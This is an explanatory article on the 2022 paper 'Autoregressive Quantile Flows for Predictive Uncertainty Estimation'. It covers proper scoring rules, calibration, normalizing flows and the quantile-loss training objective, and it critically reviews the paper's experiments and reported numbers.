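# Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation (Si, Bishop and Kuleshov, ICLR 2022)

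## Forecast distributions, how they are scored, and normalizing flows

*Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) is a machine learning paper by Phillip Si, Allan Bishop and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell University and Cornell Tech. Si posted a first version on 9 December 2021. The authors presented it as a spotlight, a label for a small share of accepted papers, at the Tenth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held online from 25 to 29 April 2022.

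The method lets a neural network output a probability distribution of almost any shape as its forecast. The distribution is a normalizing flow, a model that turns simple random noise into data through an invertible function. Si, Bishop and Kuleshov train the flow with a score that statisticians use to grade forecasts. Flows are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the training data the highest probability density.

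### Where a Gaussian forecast goes wrong

Many networks that forecast a continuous quantity represent their uncertainty as a Gaussian, the symmetric bell curve. For each input, the network outputs a mean and a variance, which determine every probability in the forecast. If real outcomes don't follow a bell curve, those probabilities can be wrong even when the mean and variance are correct.

In one of their synthetic tests, Si and colleagues add skewed noise from a Beta(2, 5) distribution to a smooth curve. The noise lies between 0 and 1, is densest near 0.2 and has a long right tail, with a mean of 0.286 and a standard deviation of 0.160. If a network learned both numbers exactly, its Gaussian forecast would still put almost 4% of the probability on noise below zero, which never occurs. The Gaussian's 99th percentile would be 0.66, but 2% of the noise lies above that point, so a user planning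 for rare large outcomes would meet them twice as often as the forecast implies. The error would not affect a user who needs only the average.

This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the outcome and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model, such as where the curve runs in a region with few observations, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Autoregressive quantile flows model aleatoric uncertainty. A flow trained on thirty data points can output a detailed distribution even though thirty points are too few to support the detail. In one experiment, Si and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with a separate technique, variational dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary.

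### Calibration and sharpness

Si and colleagues write $x$ for the outcome and $x'$ for the inputs. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a forecast, $F(x)$, is the probability that the outcome is at most $x$. Its inverse is the quantile function:

$$Q(\alpha) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If $Q(0.9) = 40$ in a forecast of tomorrow's sales, the forecast gives a 90% probability to sales of 40 or fewer. The CDF $F$ and the quantile function $Q$ carry the same information, but $Q$ is more convenient for finding intervals and $F$ for finding probabilities. An 80% interval runs from $Q(0.1)$ to $Q(0.9)$, and the probability that the outcome falls between $a$ and $b$ is $F(b) - F(a)$.

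A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that outcomes fall below $Q(0.9)$ on 90% of occasions. In symbols, with $Q_{x'}$ for the quantile function that the model outputs at input $x'$:

$$P\big(x \le Q_{x'}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness, or how concentrated the forecast distributions are, as a property of the forecasts alone. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

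A simulation in their paper shows why. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a number $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian, then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7 units wide. The standard calibration check computes $F(x)$ for every outcome and tests whether the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues found essentially flat histograms for both forecasters, and for two more with deliberate errors built in, so a calibration check alone cannot identify the best forecast.

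### Proper scores

A scoring rule does better because it gives each pair of forecast and outcome a single loss. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution $G$, no forecast has a lower expected loss than $G$. It is strictly proper if only $G$ reaches that minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the theory and stress that the same rules can be used to train models as well as evaluate them. Maximum likelihood, for example, minimizes the logarithmic score, $-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the forecast density.

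The check score, or pinball loss, grades a forecast $q$ of one quantile, at level $\alpha$:

$$L_\alpha(x, q) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \ge q, \\ (1-\alpha)\,(q - x) & \text{if } x < q. \end{cases}$$

At level $\alpha = 0.9$, if the observed value is 15, a forecast of 12 is 3 too low and has a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while a forecast of 18 is 3 too high and has a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. These unequal penalties push the forecast $q$ up to the right quantile. Raising $q$ slightly increases the loss at rate $1-\alpha$ when the outcome is below $q$ and reduces it at rate $\alpha$ when the outcome is above. The expected increase and reduction balance where $F(q) = \alpha$, which is the definition of the $\alpha$-quantile.

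Because the check score at one level depends on one quantile only, two quite different distributions can tie. Averaging over all levels between 0 and 1 removes the tie and gives the quantile loss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also grades the whole distribution, but through the CDF:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}\{x \le t\}\big)^2 \, dt.$$

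The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x \le t\}$ steps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, so it is the CDF of a forecast that puts all its probability on that value. If the outcome is 15, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 10 to 20 has a CRPS of 0.83, while one that puts all its probability on 12 has a CRPS of 3, which is its absolute error. The CRPS and the quantile loss are equivalent, and the paper's training method relies on this.

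Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the CRPS rewards forecasts for placing probability near the outcome. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome itself, so it becomes very large when that density is close to zero, no matter how near the outcome the rest of the probability is.

Every proper score combines calibration and sharpness in one number. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved this for outcomes with finitely many values, and Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, list the corresponding terms for the CRPS. Let $G$ be the true distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the model issues the forecast $F$. Then

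$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CRPS}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\int (F - G)^2\,dt}_{\text{calibration}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\int G\,(1 - G)\,dt}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term is zero when outcomes follow the forecast distribution. The refinement term measures how much outcomes still vary once the forecast is known. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the calibration term is zero for both the ideal and climatological forecasters, but their refinement terms are 0.56 and 0.80, respectively. The CRPS therefore distinguishes the two forecasters, which the histograms could not do.

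Bröcker further decomposes refinement as the uncertainty of the outcome, which no forecaster can change, minus a resolution term, also called sharpness. Sharpness in this sense differs slightly from the narrowness of the intervals. Kuleshov and Deshpande note that the variance of a forecast is a useful measure of sharpness but usually not a component of a proper score.

A proper score has its minimum at the true distribution, but training can only reach distributions the model can express. For example, a Gaussian network trained on the CRPS still outputs Gaussians. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that if the family of models does not contain the truth, its best-scoring member may be miscalibrated, because a gain in sharpness can outweigh a loss of calibration. Two obvious remedies are to correct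 the forecast after training and to widen the family.

### Correcting the forecast afterwards

Kuleshov had worked on after-the-fact correction four years earlier. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, leave the trained model alone and fit a second, very small model to its probabilities. The procedure, quantile recalibration, has three steps:

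1. For each data point in a calibration set, compute $F(x)$, the probability that the model gave to values at or below the one that occurred.
2. For each level $p$, count the fraction of data points with $F(x) \le p$. In a calibrated model that fraction is $p$.
3. Fit an increasing function $R$ from stated levels to observed fractions, and from then on replace every forecast $F$ by $R(F)$.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the procedure relabels it as the 80% quantile. The authors recommend isotonic regression for $R$, which fits an increasing curve without assuming a formula for it. With enough independent data from the same source, the corrected forecasts are calibrated whatever the original model.

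In their tests on eight small public regression datasets, the correction lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network every time, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on the "auto" dataset. This error is the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For Bayesian linear regression, the correction reduced the error on six datasets and slightly increased it on the other two. They recommend using a separate calibration set, but reused the training data in these experiments because they saw no significant overfitting.

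Quantile recalibration uses the same curve $R$ for all inputs, so it can miss errors that differ between inputs. Suppose the noise is skewed right for half of the inputs and left for the other half. The two errors largely cancel when counted over all inputs, so $R$ changes the forecasts little and each keeps its wrong shape.

A correction also cannot add information that the original forecast lacked. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves this for classification. Recalibrating a score can reduce the calibration term to zero, but the remaining term does not depend on the recalibration. The same reasoning applies to regression because $R(F)$ is a function of $F$. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that correcting an overconfident model can make its forecasts less sharp. Kuleshov and Deshpande later developed a stronger form of recalibration that treats different forecasts differently.

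The 2022 paper uses the other remedy, making the forecast itself more flexible so that the network can learn a separate distribution shape for each input. This requires a very broad family of distributions that a network can still describe with a manageable set of parameters, which normalizing flows provide. Greater flexibility does not remove all miscalibration, however. Wessel and colleagues tested increasingly flexible models of British wind speeds, and even the most flexible were miscalibrated for extreme winds.

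### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from noise $z$ with a simple known density $p_z$, such as a uniform or a Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible, differentiable function $f$ to get $x = f(z)$. To sample from the model, one draws $z$ and applies $f$. The density of $x$ follows from the change-of-variables formula, here in the form that Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give in their review:

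$$p_x(x) = p_z(z)\,\big|\det J_f(z)\big|^{-1}, \qquad z = f^{-1}(x).$$

$J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs of $f$ with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a tiny volume around $z$. The probability inside that volume stays the same, so the density falls where $f$ expands the volume and rises where $f$ shrinks it.

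In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of $f$. If $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x = -\ln(1 - z)$, the slope is $1/(1-z)$, which equals $e^{x}$, so the density of $x$ is $e^{-x}$. This flow turns a uniform distribution into an exponential one, whose strong right skew no Gaussian can match. The function $-\ln(1-z)$ is also the quantile function of the exponential distribution. In general, an increasing one-dimensional flow on uniform noise is a quantile function, and its inverse is a CDF.

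With more dimensions the determinant becomes the obstacle. For $d$ components a general determinant takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, roughly a billion for a thousand components, and maximum likelihood needs one for every data point at every training step. Autoregressive flows avoid the cost by producing the components one at a time:

$$x_j = \tau(z_j;\, h_j), \qquad h_j = c_j(x_{<j}).$$

Here $x_{<j}$ stands for the components before the $j$-th. The conditioner $c_j$ is a network that maps them to parameters $h_j$. The transformer $\tau$ (no relation to the Transformer architecture of language models) is an increasing function of one variable that turns the noise $z_j$ into $x_j$, and $h_j$ determines its shape. In a forecast of electricity use over a day, the flow would sample the first hour's use, feed it to the conditioner to get the distribution for the second hour, and continue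 this way through the twenty-fourth.

No component depends on noise that comes later in the order, so every entry on one side of the Jacobian's diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, and the log-density reduces to a sum of $d$ simple terms:

$$\log p_x(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left[ \log p_z(z_j) - \log \frac{\partial \tau}{\partial z_j}(z_j;\, h_j) \right].$$

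The one-at-a-time form loses little generality. Papamakarios and colleagues show that an autoregressive flow can represent any distribution with a positive density and smooth conditional probabilities, if $\tau$ and the conditioners are flexible enough. The construction uses the quantile function of each component given the earlier ones.

How much of that range a flow covers in practice depends on $\tau$. The simplest choice is a straight line, $\tau(z_j) = a_j z_j + b_j$. With Gaussian noise, this makes each component Gaussian given the earlier ones, so the flow again cannot capture the skewed outcome. A neural network with only positive weights is also increasing and can approximate any increasing curve, but its inverse generally has no formula and must be found by numerical search. Maximum likelihood training uses the map from data to noise, while sampling uses the map from noise to data,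 so a flow of this kind that is quick to train by likelihood is slow to sample from.

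## The training objective and what it allows

Si and colleagues replace maximum likelihood with an objective that lets the network run from noise to data during training, the same direction used for sampling. For a one-dimensional outcome, the flow is a quantile function $Q$ and its inverse is a CDF $F$. A network can model either one, using the quantile loss to train $Q$ or the CRPS to train $F$.

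### Two losses with the same minimum

In symbols, the quantile loss (QL) is

$$\mathrm{QL}(Q, x) = \int_0^1 L_\alpha\big(x, Q(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Proposition 1 of the paper relates it to the CRPS. For any CDF $F$ and observed value $x$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = a \cdot \mathrm{QL}(F^{-1}, x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

Si and colleagues describe this as statistical folk knowledge and leave the constants open. A short calculation gives $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. The first step is to split the CRPS at the observed value:

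$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{x} F(t)^2\, dt + \int_{x}^{\infty} \big(1 - F(t)\big)^2\, dt.$$

In the first integral, $F(t)^2$ equals $\int_0^{F(t)} 2\alpha\, d\alpha$, so a level $\alpha$ contributes $2\alpha$ at every $t$ between $Q(\alpha)$ and $x$. Its total contribution is $2\alpha\,(x - Q(\alpha))$, which is twice the check score of a quantile forecast that is too low. By the same argument, the second integral gives twice the check score of the forecasts that are too high.

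Take a uniform forecast on $[0,1]$, so that $F(t) = t$ and $Q(\alpha) = \alpha$, and an observation of 0.7:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_0^{0.7} t^2\, dt + \int_{0.7}^1 (1-t)^2\, dt = \frac{0.343 + 0.027}{3} \approx 0.1233,$$

$$\mathrm{QL} = \int_0^{0.7} \alpha(0.7 - \alpha)\, d\alpha + \int_{0.7}^1 (1-\alpha)(\alpha - 0.7)\, d\alpha = \frac{0.343 + 0.027}{6} \approx 0.0617.$$

The quantile loss is half the CRPS, so the same distribution minimizes both. The choice between them determines which function the network represents and how the computer estimates the integral.

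### Forward and reverse training

When $Q$ or $F$ is a neural network, the integrals usually have no convenient formula, so Si and colleagues estimate them by random sampling. To fit a quantile function $f(x', \alpha)$, they repeat four steps:

1. Draw a level $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a training example $(x', x)$, or a batch of them.
3. Compute the predicted quantile $q = f(x', \alpha)$.
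4. Take a gradient step on the check score $L_\alpha(x, q)$.

In the uniform example, a draw of $\alpha = 0.4$ gives a loss of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and a draw of $\alpha = 0.9$ gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The average over many draws approaches 0.0617.

Si and colleagues call this forward training. The level $\alpha$ is the flow's noise $z$, so each step generates a value and compares it with a real one. They liken the process to a generative adversarial network, but forward training doesn't need the second network that such a generator learns from, which is trained to distinguish generated data from real data.

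One weakness is that the gradient depends only on whether the prediction was too high or too low, not on how far off it was. Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos (2018) point out in *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling* that this makes gradients noisier and can worsen the final samples. They use a squared penalty for small errors, which smooths training but no longer targets the exact quantile. Si and colleagues use the check score without this change.

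Reverse training fits the CDF $F$ with the CRPS. Each step draws a threshold $t$ from a range around the observed value $x$, computes $F(t)$, and reduces the squared gap between $F(t)$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x \le t\}$. In effect, the network learns to predict whether the outcome will be at or below each threshold. Si and colleagues choose the range by a heuristic. If it is too narrow, the ends of the CDF get no direct training, because thresholds outside the range never enter the loss.

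Maximum likelihood also runs from data to noise, but it uses the observed value itself instead of a random threshold.

### From one component to many

For outcomes with $d$ components, Si and colleagues apply the one-dimensional loss to each component and add the results. For $n$ data points, the forward objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{QL}\big(Q_{h_{ij}},\, x_{ij}\big), \qquad h_{ij} = c_j(x_{i,<j}),$$

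where $c_j$ is the conditioner. Reverse training uses the CRPS and $F_{h_{ij}}$ instead.

A sum of one-dimensional losses can recover a joint distribution because of the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Given the earlier components, the expected loss on component $j$ is lowest when $Q_{h_{ij}}$ is the true conditional quantile function. If the model is flexible enough to match every true conditional distribution, it can minimize every term at once, and the product of its conditionals is then the true joint density.

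Conditioning each component on the earlier ones is essential. Ostrovski and colleagues consider two simpler designs. One uses the same random level for all components, so they rise and fall together. A household whose electricity use was at its 90th percentile at 8 a.m. would then be at its 90th percentile all day. The other draws a separate level for each component but does not condition on earlier ones, so the components are independent. A model that combines separate levels with conditioning can represent any dependence between components.

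A model that cannot fit every conditional has to accept larger errors in some components to reduce errors in others. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so components with larger numerical values count for more unless the user rescales them. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a component only adds a constant to the score.

### Transformers and regression

Any increasing function can serve as the transformer $\tau$. An affine transformer with Gaussian noise gives the quantile function $\mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian CDF. This is the masked autoregressive flow, an existing model that can be trained with either maximum likelihood or the new losses. Piecewise linear transformers are more flexible and still have an exact inverse.

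The most flexible option is a monotone neural network, with only positive weights. Huang, Krueger and colleagues proved in *Neural Autoregressive Flows* (2018) that such a network is strictly increasing if its activation functions are. In their design, the conditioner outputs the weights of a small transformer network, and one or two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units worked well. The network's curve can have several steep and flat stretches, which give the density several peaks.

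A conditioner that outputs all those weights grows quickly with the width of the transformer. De Cao, Titov and Aziz (2019), in *Block Neural Autoregressive Flow*, removed the separate conditioner and matched the performance of Huang and colleagues' flows with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Si and colleagues similarly use a single network that takes $z_j$ and the earlier components and outputs $x_j$. Only the path from $z_j$ needs positive weights. If the weights on the earlier components were positive too, $x_j$ could never decrease when an earlier component increased.

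Quantile flow regression (QFR) makes the flow depend on input features $x'$. A network $g$ processes the features, and the conditioner becomes $c_j(x_{<j}, g(x'))$. One optimization trains all the parts. With a single outcome variable, QFR reduces to a network $f(x', \alpha)$ that takes the quantile level $\alpha$ as an extra input. CDF regression (CDFR) instead takes a threshold and outputs a probability.

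The two versions make different quantities easy to compute:

| Quantity | Network models $Q$ (QFR) | Network models $F$ (CDFR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | $Q(z)$ for uniform $z$ | Search for $x$ with $F(x) = z$ |
| 80% interval | $Q(0.1)$ to $Q(0.9)$ | Two searches |
| Probability of a value between $a$ and $b$ | Two searches | $F(b) - F(a)$ |
| Density at $x$ | Search for $\alpha$ with $Q(\alpha) = x$, then $1/Q'(\alpha)$ | $F'(x)$ |

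The searches take little computation in one dimension. Bisection halves the remaining interval at every step, so it finds a level to within one millionth in 20 steps.

When the outcome has several components, the joint density is the product of the conditional densities, but most event probabilities require simulation. To estimate the chance that a day's electricity use exceeds some limit, a user would sample many days from the flow and calculate the fraction above the limit. With 1,000 samples and a true probability of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

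Si and colleagues also apply CDFR to classification by treating class labels as numbers. For classes 0 and 1, they estimate the probability of class 0 as $(F(1-\epsilon) - F(0))/2$, where $\epsilon$ is small. The minus sign appears to be a misprint. A correct CDF equals the probability of class 0 at both points, so the printed formula would always give zero, while a plus sign would give the right probability.

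### How much of the Jacobian disappears

Si and colleagues write in their abstract that the objective "does not require calculating computationally expensive determinants of Jacobians." This is true of the loss, which doesn't use the change-of-variables formula. But it saves less computation than the quote suggests, because autoregressive flows already have a triangular Jacobian, whose determinant is easy to compute. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on this structure. Compared with maximum likelihood on the same flow, the method avoids computing the $d$ transformer slopes and differentiating them during training.

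Using a loss that does not depend on the transformer's slopes can also make training more robust. In *Neural Spline Flows*, Durkan, Bekasov and colleagues (2019) built transformers from curved segments and had to match the slopes where the curve meets its straight tails. Without this match, the likelihood jumped at those points, and they found that optimization failed. The quantile loss depends only on the transformer's values, so it does not jump when the slope changes suddenly. However, the randomly sampled quantile levels add noise to the loss, whereas the likelihood of a data point in these flows is exact.

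The autoregressive form also reduces the joint distribution to one-dimensional conditionals, which is necessary because the check score applies to one number at a time. Kuleshov's group later extended the approach to flows that are not fully autoregressive.

### Sampling from flexible flows

Si and colleagues state that most non-affine flows work only for density estimation and that theirs is the first to allow generation. Earlier work contradicts the broad version of this claim.

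Huang and colleagues had noted that their flows can be inverted by numerical approximation. Bisection would take a few dozen evaluations of a small network per component. They also used their flows directly to generate samples, running the network from noise to data, and captured distributions with several peaks better than affine flows did. In that experiment, however, they fitted the flow to a known density function, not a dataset.

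Durkan and colleagues use a spline as the transformer. A spline is a curve made of segments, and here each segment is a ratio of two quadratic polynomials, so computing the exact inverse only requires solving a quadratic equation. This sacrificed little flexibility. The autoregressive version had a higher test likelihood than the flows of Huang and colleagues on three of five standard datasets and a lower one on the other two. Another version, which transforms half of the components at a time, generated color images in a single pass. Si and colleagues cite this paper and list splines among the transformers that their framework supports.

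Forward training fits a monotone network to data in the noise-to-data direction, so sampling needs no numerical inversion. Sampling still produces components one at a time, so a $d$-dimensional sample takes $d$ passes through the conditioner.

Forward training also makes densities harder to compute. Finding the density of a data point requires searching for the noise value that produced each component, although these searches can run in parallel. Si and colleagues report no log-likelihood for their neural flow in the image-generation experiment.

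### Earlier uses of the loss

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) had already used the quantile loss with random levels in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained game-playing agents to predict the distribution of their future reward. Their network takes a random level as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 218% of the human baseline, compared with 193% for an earlier method that learned a fixed set of quantiles. Si and colleagues describe their own work as a generalization of this one to normalizing flows.

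Ostrovski and colleagues extended implicit quantile networks to many dimensions in the same year and tested their model on images. The model draws one random quantile level per component, conditions on the earlier components and trains with a smoothed quantile loss, which is very close to the 2022 paper's forward objective. Ostrovski and colleagues also proved that the expected quantile loss equals a constant plus a divergence between the true and predicted distributions. By the calculation above, that divergence is half the integrated squared gap between the two CDFs.

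The one-dimensional regression method also has a close precedent. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, trained a network $f(x, \tau)$ on the check score with a fresh random level $\tau$ for each example. One-dimensional QFR uses the same training step. Only their method and a Gaussian network produced reasonably calibrated 95% intervals on all eight public regression datasets. Their intervals were narrower than the Gaussian ones on five datasets, wider on two and equal on one. They left outcomes with several components to future work.

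Si and colleagues mention that others had used the loss for "conditional distributions in autoregressive models," which fits the work of Ostrovski and colleagues, but for this they cite two reinforcement learning papers led by Dabney. The reference list of the third version, which Si posted in February 2023, contains neither *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling* nor *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*.

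Unlike these predecessors, the 2022 paper requires the learned function to be invertible, which makes the model a true flow with a density. It also adds the matching CDF version and uses these flows as the output of regression models that predict several outcomes.

### When quantiles cross

Invertibility depends on the network being increasing in $\alpha$, and the check score does not enforce this. Suppose a sales model outputs 42 for the 80% quantile and 40 for the 90% quantile. It then gives a 90% probability to sales of at most 40 but only 80% to sales of at most 42, which is impossible. When quantiles cross like this, the function has no unique inverse and the density formula can give negative values. Sampling still works, because any function of uniform noise defines some distribution, but the network's outputs are no longer the quantiles of that distribution.

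Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that training one network on all quantile levels greatly reduces crossing, but their method does not rule it out. Dabney and colleagues impose no constraint either, and *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) distinguishes their networks from later variants that enforce the correct order. *Learning Quantile Functions Without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-Free Time Series Forecasting* (Park, Maddix and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple network layer to prevent crossing.

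Si and colleagues define their flows as strictly increasing and specify a monotone network for their electricity forecasts. For the regression tests on small public datasets, they describe only ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They mention no constraint on the weights, so the quantiles in those tests may cross. Even positive weights would not make such a network strictly increasing, because ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, and the network's output is flat wherever all the units in a layer are at zero. The paper's check scores and calibration errors would not reveal crossing, since they are computed separately for each quantile level.

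## The paper's own experiments

Si and colleagues test their flows on synthetic data, small regression and classification datasets, object detection, electricity forecasting, density estimation and image generation. They evaluate most forecasts by the CRPS or by the check score averaged over the levels 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. They also train their own models on these losses, while most competing models are trained by maximum likelihood.

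Comparing models by CRPS gives the flows an advantage because they were trained on it. When a model cannot express the true distribution, the parameters with the highest likelihood usually differ from those with the lowest CRPS. A model trained on likelihood can therefore have a worse CRPS even if its distributions are just as flexible. Users who care about the CRPS may not mind, but they cannot tell from such a result whether the flexible shape helped or only the change of loss. Comparisons between models trained with the same loss are more informative, as are measures that no model was trained on, such as calibration error.

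None of the paper's 11 tables has error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The reviewers still rated the paper well, giving it scores of 8 ("accept, good paper"), 8 and 6 (marginally above the threshold), as listed in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2022 OpenReview Data* (GitHub user fedebotu, 2021). The average of 7.33 put the paper 193rd among 3,262 submissions.

### Synthetic data

The true distribution of synthetic data is known, so comparing its score with a model's shows how much the model could still improve. The one-dimensional tests add Gaussian, Beta(2, 5) or Poisson noise to the curve $\sin(x'/2) + x'/10$. All models use the same network except for the final layer.

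With Beta noise, the autoregressive quantile flow (AQF) had a CRPS of 0.460 and a Gaussian model had 0.547. The best possible score, that of the true distribution, was 0.443, so the AQF's score was 4% above the best and the Gaussian's was 23% above it.

The Gaussian's shape can explain very little of that gap. For Beta(2, 5) noise, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.0899, and a Gaussian with the right mean and variance has 0.0906, which is less than 1% worse. The published values are about five times larger, perhaps because Si and colleagues rescaled the data, but rescaling would not change the ratios. Unless the experiment differed from its description in some other way, the Gaussian network must have learned a poor mean or variance.

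Calibration error is better evidence about shape. Here it is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated level and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile:

| Noise | AQF | 99 separate quantile models | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Beta(2, 5) | 1.39 | 1.75 | 4.63 |
| Poisson | 2.76 | 2.57 | 17.64 |

A Gaussian with the right mean and variance would have an error of about 2.9 points on Beta noise, so the wrong shape could account for more than half of the 4.63 points. With Gaussian noise, the Gaussian model did slightly better than the flow, as expected when its assumption is true. The Poisson row is harder to interpret because Poisson outcomes are whole numbers, and even the exact quantiles of a discrete distribution do not match every probability level.

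In a further comparison, the more flexible flow's point predictions were about as accurate as the Gaussian's, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.017 against 1.016.

For outcomes with several components, Si and colleagues build a chain in which each component equals $5\sin(u/3) + u$ plus standard Gaussian noise, where $u$ is the previous component. They compare the flow with a Gaussian Markov random field, which assumes that all components together follow a multivariate Gaussian, and with a multivariate Gaussian trained on the quantile loss. The marginal CRPS grades each component separately, and the joint CRPS also depends on how the components vary together. With 50 components, the results were:

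| Model | Marginal CRPS | Joint CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Markov random field | 1.133 | 1.345 |
| Gaussian with quantile loss | 1.058 | 1.281 |
| AQF | 1.045 | 1.238 |
| True distribution | 0.970 | 1.163 |

The flow is closest to the truth, but much of its advantage seems to come from the loss. Replacing the Markov random field with the Gaussian with quantile loss lowers the marginal CRPS by 0.075, and replacing that Gaussian with the flow lowers it by another 0.013. The same two changes lower the joint CRPS by 0.064 and 0.043. With two components the pattern is less clear, because the joint CRPS falls only slightly, from 0.701 to 0.695 and then to 0.686, and most of that drop comes from the flow.

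The chain also does not test whether flexible transformers help. Each component is Gaussian given the previous one, and only the curve linking them is nonlinear. An affine autoregressive flow with a neural conditioner could represent this distribution, but the comparison does not include one.

### Small regression datasets

The regression tests use four datasets from the UCI repository, on yacht resistance, Boston house prices, concrete strength and building energy use. Each has between 308 and 1,030 rows, and a random quarter of them forms the test set.

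Si and colleagues compare the quantile and CDF versions of their method, QFR and CDFR, with three baselines: a Gaussian network, a separate quantile model for each of 99 levels, and a mixture density network (MDN). The MDN, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it can also represent distributions that are skewed or have several peaks.

| Dataset (test rows) | Measure | Gaussian | 99 quantile models | MDN | QFR | CDFR |
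|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (77) | Check score | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.174 | 0.171 | – |
| | Calibration error | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.116 |
| Boston (about 127) | Check score | 1.547 | 1.191 | 1.115 | 0.865 | – |
| | Calibration error | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Concrete (about 258) | Check score | 2.243 | 1.563 | 2.896 | 1.191 | – |
| | Calibration error | 0.165 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
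| Energy (192) | Check score | 2.254 | 1.463 | 2.926 | 1.183 | – |
| | Calibration error | 0.165 | 0.114 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

QFR has the lowest check score on all four datasets. It beats the next best method by only 2% on Yacht, but by 19% to 24% on the other three. On Concrete and Energy, the next best method is the set of 99 quantile models, which are also trained on the check score, so the choice of loss does not explain QFR's lead on those two datasets.

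The mixture density network is better calibrated than QFR on Yacht and Concrete, and slightly worse on Boston and Energy. Most of these differences are too small to interpret. On Yacht, with 77 independent test rows, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.036 by chance, which is more than either model's error. On Concrete, the error expected by chance is about 0.020, so QFR's error of 0.046 probably reflects some real miscalibration. The Gaussian network's errors are well above the chance level on every dataset.

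On Concrete, the mixture density network was well calibrated but inaccurate, with a mean absolute error of 9.0 compared with 2.9 for QFR. A model can be calibrated and still provide little information about individual cases, like the climatological forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. The network's check score was also worse than the Gaussian's. Because a single Gaussian is a special case of a mixture, this points to a problem in training rather than a lack of flexibility.

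The Gaussian baseline may have a similar problem. Its mean absolute error on Concrete was 6.3, more than twice QFR's, although both networks are the same size. Some of QFR's lead must therefore come from better-centered forecasts, not only from better shapes. Si and colleagues give the learning and dropout rates for QFR and CDFR but not for the baselines, so it is hard to judge whether they tuned the baselines equally well.

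Some of the published numbers also look wrong. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss (the check score), so QFR's check score of 0.865 on Boston implies a CRPS of about 1.7, but Si and colleagues report 0.025. On Concrete and Energy they report 0.697 and 0.578, while the check scores imply about 2.4 for both. The Gaussian's two scores agree to within 15% on every dataset. The check scores are therefore the safer evidence, although most methods score nearly the same on Concrete as on Energy, which is odd for two unrelated quantities in different units.

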